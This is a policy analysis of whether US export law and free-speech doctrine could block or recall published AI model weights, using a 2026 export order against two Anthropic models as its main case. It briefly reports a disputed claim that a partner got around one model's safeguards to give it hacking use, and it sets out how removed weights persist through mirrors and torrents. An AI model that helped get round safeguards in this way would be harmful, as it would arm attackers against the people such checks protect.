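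The order of releases matters in every case, because withholding an open model could prevent a great deal of harm if it is the first to cross a dangerous threshold but would prevent very little if it is the fifth and the other four remain available. The evidence on hacking is therefore a stronger reason to prepare for the first open model that can complete Zero Energy than to restrict another model like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

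## Whether law can stop weights from being published or take them back

A government that decides a model is too dangerous to publish needs a legal way to stop its developer. In the United States, the most likely tool is export control, which requires companies to get permission to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to force two of Anthropic's closed models offline worldwide, though its legal basis for doing so was doubtful. The department would have a stronger legal case for stopping an American developer from publishing weights, but it would have to act before the weights were uploaded.

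### What American export law covers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use products under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of products that need a licence, and can also require one for an unlisted product if the likely user or use is dangerous enough. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) found that the listed controls on AI mostly concern hardware, and the few on software cover only specialised closed models.

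If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, even though the technology hasn't crossed a border. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

US export controls generally don't cover technology and software that are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. This exclusion lets American developers upload weights without a licence, but it has exceptions for some encryption software and for gun designs that a person can load straight into a 3D printer, which remain controlled even when published. Weights are also files that people load into a machine rather than read, so BIS could plausibly write a similar exception for them.

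In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The new category, 4E091, covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It left out published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Officials said that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights currently outweighed the risks, and that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

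The officials' reasoning depended on the state of the technology, and it is weaker now that an open model can match Mythos 5 at hacking. The next administration soon abandoned the rule. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). When officials became alarmed about a particular model a year later, the control list had no category in force that covered it.

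### The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring two of its models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The models were Claude Fable 5, which the public could use, and the more capable Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected customers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

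The document was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but those letters concerned particular customers, while Lutnick's covered every foreigner.

Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order also covered many of the people who build such models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, although the order did not cover those who had become citizens or permanent residents.

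The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. He said this gave Fable the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find.

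The government said it issued the order because of misuse, so this is a rare case of the misuse argument leading directly to a restriction, though on closed models. But the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if misuse was its only concern. Some observers suspected that it was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

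In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, also had the ability that worried him. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* makes a similar objection, arguing that an export control works only on something that "lives in one place". It cites British tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Those tests used an earlier version of Mythos, so they don't show that another model matched Mythos 5.

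Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the licence requirement, he ended it for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

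Customers began to regain access to Fable the next day. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. After the first step, Axios had reported that it was unclear how the company had resolved the original concerns. In the same weeks, the government put OpenAI's new model through reviews that OpenAI called unsustainable.

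### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Anthropic's customers used Fable and Mythos by sending questions to the company's servers, and never received the weights. Several lawyers doubt that export law covers this kind of access.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions in which BIS concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. BIS issued the last of them in 2014 and still has all three on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use and would be largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

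Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the objection that a foreign rival could still obtain the technology by distilling a hosted model. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers probably shouldn't count as a controlled release just because someone could use them to distil the model.

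Lutnick's legal grounds also didn't fit a worldwide order well. One was a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet he applied it to Canadians. The other was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and the members of Congress questioned whether he had done the required consultation.

The government's best argument is that export rules cover information necessary to develop or use a controlled product, which Rozenshtein thinks arguably includes some model outputs that would help a foreign attacker. If the safeguards didn't work, blocking all foreign access might be the only sure way to stop such outputs. But Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't identify any controlled product that their answers would help someone build. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's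 case persuasive because it makes sense to stop a possible leak first and settle the technical merits later. That is a reason to act quickly, but it doesn't show that the law allowed this action.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left its legality unsettled, and another commerce secretary could try the same thing.

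### Whether the same power could stop a publication

An order against publishing weights would avoid most of this dispute, because the developer would be handing over the model itself. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export control. If Anthropic had planned to upload Fable's weights to Hugging Face that June, Lutnick's letter would have required a licence, since foreigners could download the file. His military-intelligence ground would also have been stronger, because Anthropic can turn away a customer it suspects of working for Chinese intelligence but can't screen the people who download a public file.

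The main obstacle is the exclusion for published software. A developer would argue that uploading the weights publishes them, so they need no licence. The government could answer that the weights were still unpublished when the letter arrived, and that a company can't escape a licence requirement by violating it. No court has decided this for weights. BIS would have a stronger legal case if it first amended the exclusion, as it did for gun designs. It could do this quickly, because Congress exempted export rules from the usual requirement for public consultation.

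Another option, which Mayer Brown suggests for AI models in general, is to list them under 0Y521, a temporary category for technologies that BIS has only just decided to control. BIS would publish the technical thresholds, so developers would know in advance which models the control covered. Without published thresholds, a start-up might spend months preparing an open release and receive a letter the day before it.

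Before listing an emerging technology for control, officials must consider how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect American development, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. Cremean thinks many controls on AI software would be ineffective. An American open model that trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a poor candidate, because foreigners could download something better. The case for control would be much stronger if the model were far ahead of every published rival, but the control would still apply to American developers and not to Moonshot, the developer of Kimi.

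Officials would also have to know that a release was coming. Meta announced the open release of Muse Spark 1.2 nine weeks in advance, which would have been ample time to send a letter. If a developer announced and uploaded a model in the same minute, officials could not send one in time unless they had already learned of the plan through a review.

A developer that received a letter would struggle to challenge it in court. Cremean finds that judges tend to uphold export decisions, and the 2018 act rules out most ordinary grounds for suing a federal agency. The developer could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

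### Weights and freedom of speech

The constitutional argument goes back to the 1990s, when the government required a licence to post strong encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method and wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. The licensing system was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens, and it gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. The ruling has little force as precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules.

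Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges added that code also has a practical function, which courts must weigh too. They sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the rules. Under the standard they described, intermediate scrutiny, the government may restrict code to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, as long as it doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

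Bernstein and Junger wrote their code themselves, but nobody writes weights. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) argues that weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that people can't read weights, so a developer who publishes them conveys no particular message. It argues that even if weights were partly expressive, courts would uphold a rule against publishing a model that could help cause mass casualties, because the rule would concern what the model does. Lawfare has also published the opposite view, that language models are "pure speech" and deserve the strongest protection.

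Weights are probably somewhere in between. Researchers study them to learn how models work and share them partly for that purpose, which resembles the exchange of ideas in Junger's case. But the same file is also used to run the model, so a court that accepted the comparison would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. A ban limited to models that failed a serious test for biological weapons would then have a good chance of surviving. A ban on all open weights would be much harder to defend, since most open models are harmless.

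In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech. He argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway, which would make the system more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech.

The usual protections against abuse in systems that license speech come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, the censor must go to court and prove the case for banning it, and the court must rule promptly. A similar system for weights might give the government 30 days to test a model. To block its release after that, officials would have to persuade a judge that the model was dangerous. If necessary, they could show the judge secret evidence in private.

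Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, and the company says it received only verbal evidence. Judicial oversight would slow the government somewhat, but it would also make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. Amodei, who wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, has asked for safeguards against political favouritism.

### Reaching copies that already exist

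Export law is much less useful once weights have been published, because it mostly doesn't cover published weights, and an Ohio company that runs a model in Ohio exports nothing. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks such controls can still help, "but only at the right chokepoints". Congress would probably have to pass a new law to ban the domestic use of an American model. The government has other powers over Chinese models, but these also have gaps.

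Under such a law, inference providers would be the easiest to control because they advertise which models they sell. Stout, who wants to abandon export controls that don't work, argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. They can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, so a government might achieve more by regulating them than by forbidding them to offer a model.

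Hugging Face would have to obey an American order to remove a model. It could find exact copies by their hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the site would also need to compare the weights to catch fine-tuned versions. People could still download the model from ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba, or through BitTorrent, which lets users get files from one another without a central site.

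Cloud companies would find a ban harder to enforce. Amazon could remove a model from its own catalogue in a day, but it also rents out computers without necessarily knowing what customers run on them. To find a banned model, it might have to inspect the machines customers rent, which customers would resist and encryption can prevent. A more workable rule would require cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone renting enough chips to run a very large model. That would discourage some criminals, though others would use false names or foreign providers.

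Large businesses would mostly comply, because they have auditors and lawyers, and an employee might report them if they didn't. They would mainly struggle to find out whether a product they had bought contained a banned model under another name.

The law can do little about private copies. At four bits per weight, Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Congress could make possessing a dangerous model a crime, but the police would still need a reason to search a particular computer. Prosecutors would mostly use such a law against people they had already caught doing something else.

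For the largest models, hardware is a more serious limit. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 needs:

2.8 × 10¹² weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

A server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has about 1.5 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold the model. Few individuals own such a server, but a criminal group could rent one. Controls on chip sales make these servers harder to get in some countries but don't affect those already in use. Engineers have proposed chips that could verify what they are running, but existing chips lack this feature, so it would take years to make a difference.

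### Business users and determined attackers

MacCarthy expects a ban to drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would avoid it as they avoid other things sold on the dark web. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, also thinks governments could stop businesses from using open models. MacCarthy quotes an opposing view from the reporter Tony Peng, that legitimate Americans would lose access to the models while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

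Stopping business use is enough to reduce dependence on a foreign supplier or protect American companies' revenue. But a ban would prevent misuse only to the extent that attackers depend on services it would close.

Some attackers depend on hosting services, like the hackers whose malware in Ukraine used Qwen through Hugging Face, though a group like that could have run its own copy. A ban would be a bigger obstacle for a teenager who had never set up a server, and it might prevent a fair number of crude attacks. It would do little against a professional ransomware gang. It would offer almost no reassurance about biological weapons, since one capable group with one surviving copy could cause a catastrophe.

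### What happened to weights that were withdrawn

Developers and hosts have tried to withdraw weights several times. Copies remained available in all four of these cases:

| Model | Attempted withdrawal | Reason | What happened to copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | Hugging Face disabled downloads in June 2022 | Its maker had trained it on posts from a notoriously hateful forum | Users shared it through the Internet Archive |
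| Llama, first version | Meta sent takedown requests from March 2023 | Somebody had leaked weights meant for approved researchers | Users kept sharing it through BitTorrent |
| WizardLM-2 | Microsoft researchers removed it in April 2024 | They had skipped a required test for toxic output | Users uploaded it to Hugging Face again, and inference providers sold access |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | The developer Runway deleted it in August 2024 | Runway gave none | Users put a copy back on Hugging Face |

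The WizardLM-2 case shows how little time a developer has to correct a mistake. Microsoft's researchers removed the model about a day after publishing it, but people had already saved the files. The licence allowed anyone to redistribute them, so Microsoft had no obvious legal claim against those who did.

No government threatened hosts with penalties in any of these cases. Hugging Face could leave the new copies of WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion online because no law required it to remove them. Under a legal ban, those copies would have been harder to find, and American inference providers could not have sold access openly.

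The closest example of a government order involves gun designs. In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for a 3D-printed plastic pistol. Within days the State Department, which controls weapons exports, told the group to take them down. It complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and file-sharing sites kept offering them. The group sued on free-speech grounds. In 2016 a federal appeals court gave more weight to national security and refused to suspend the restrictions while the case continued. It did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

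The pistol files were tiny compared with Kimi K3, which is more than a terabyte even when compressed. Far fewer people would store and share a model of that size, so an order issued within hours of publication might cover most of the copies. After a few days, companies and research groups in many countries would have their own copies.
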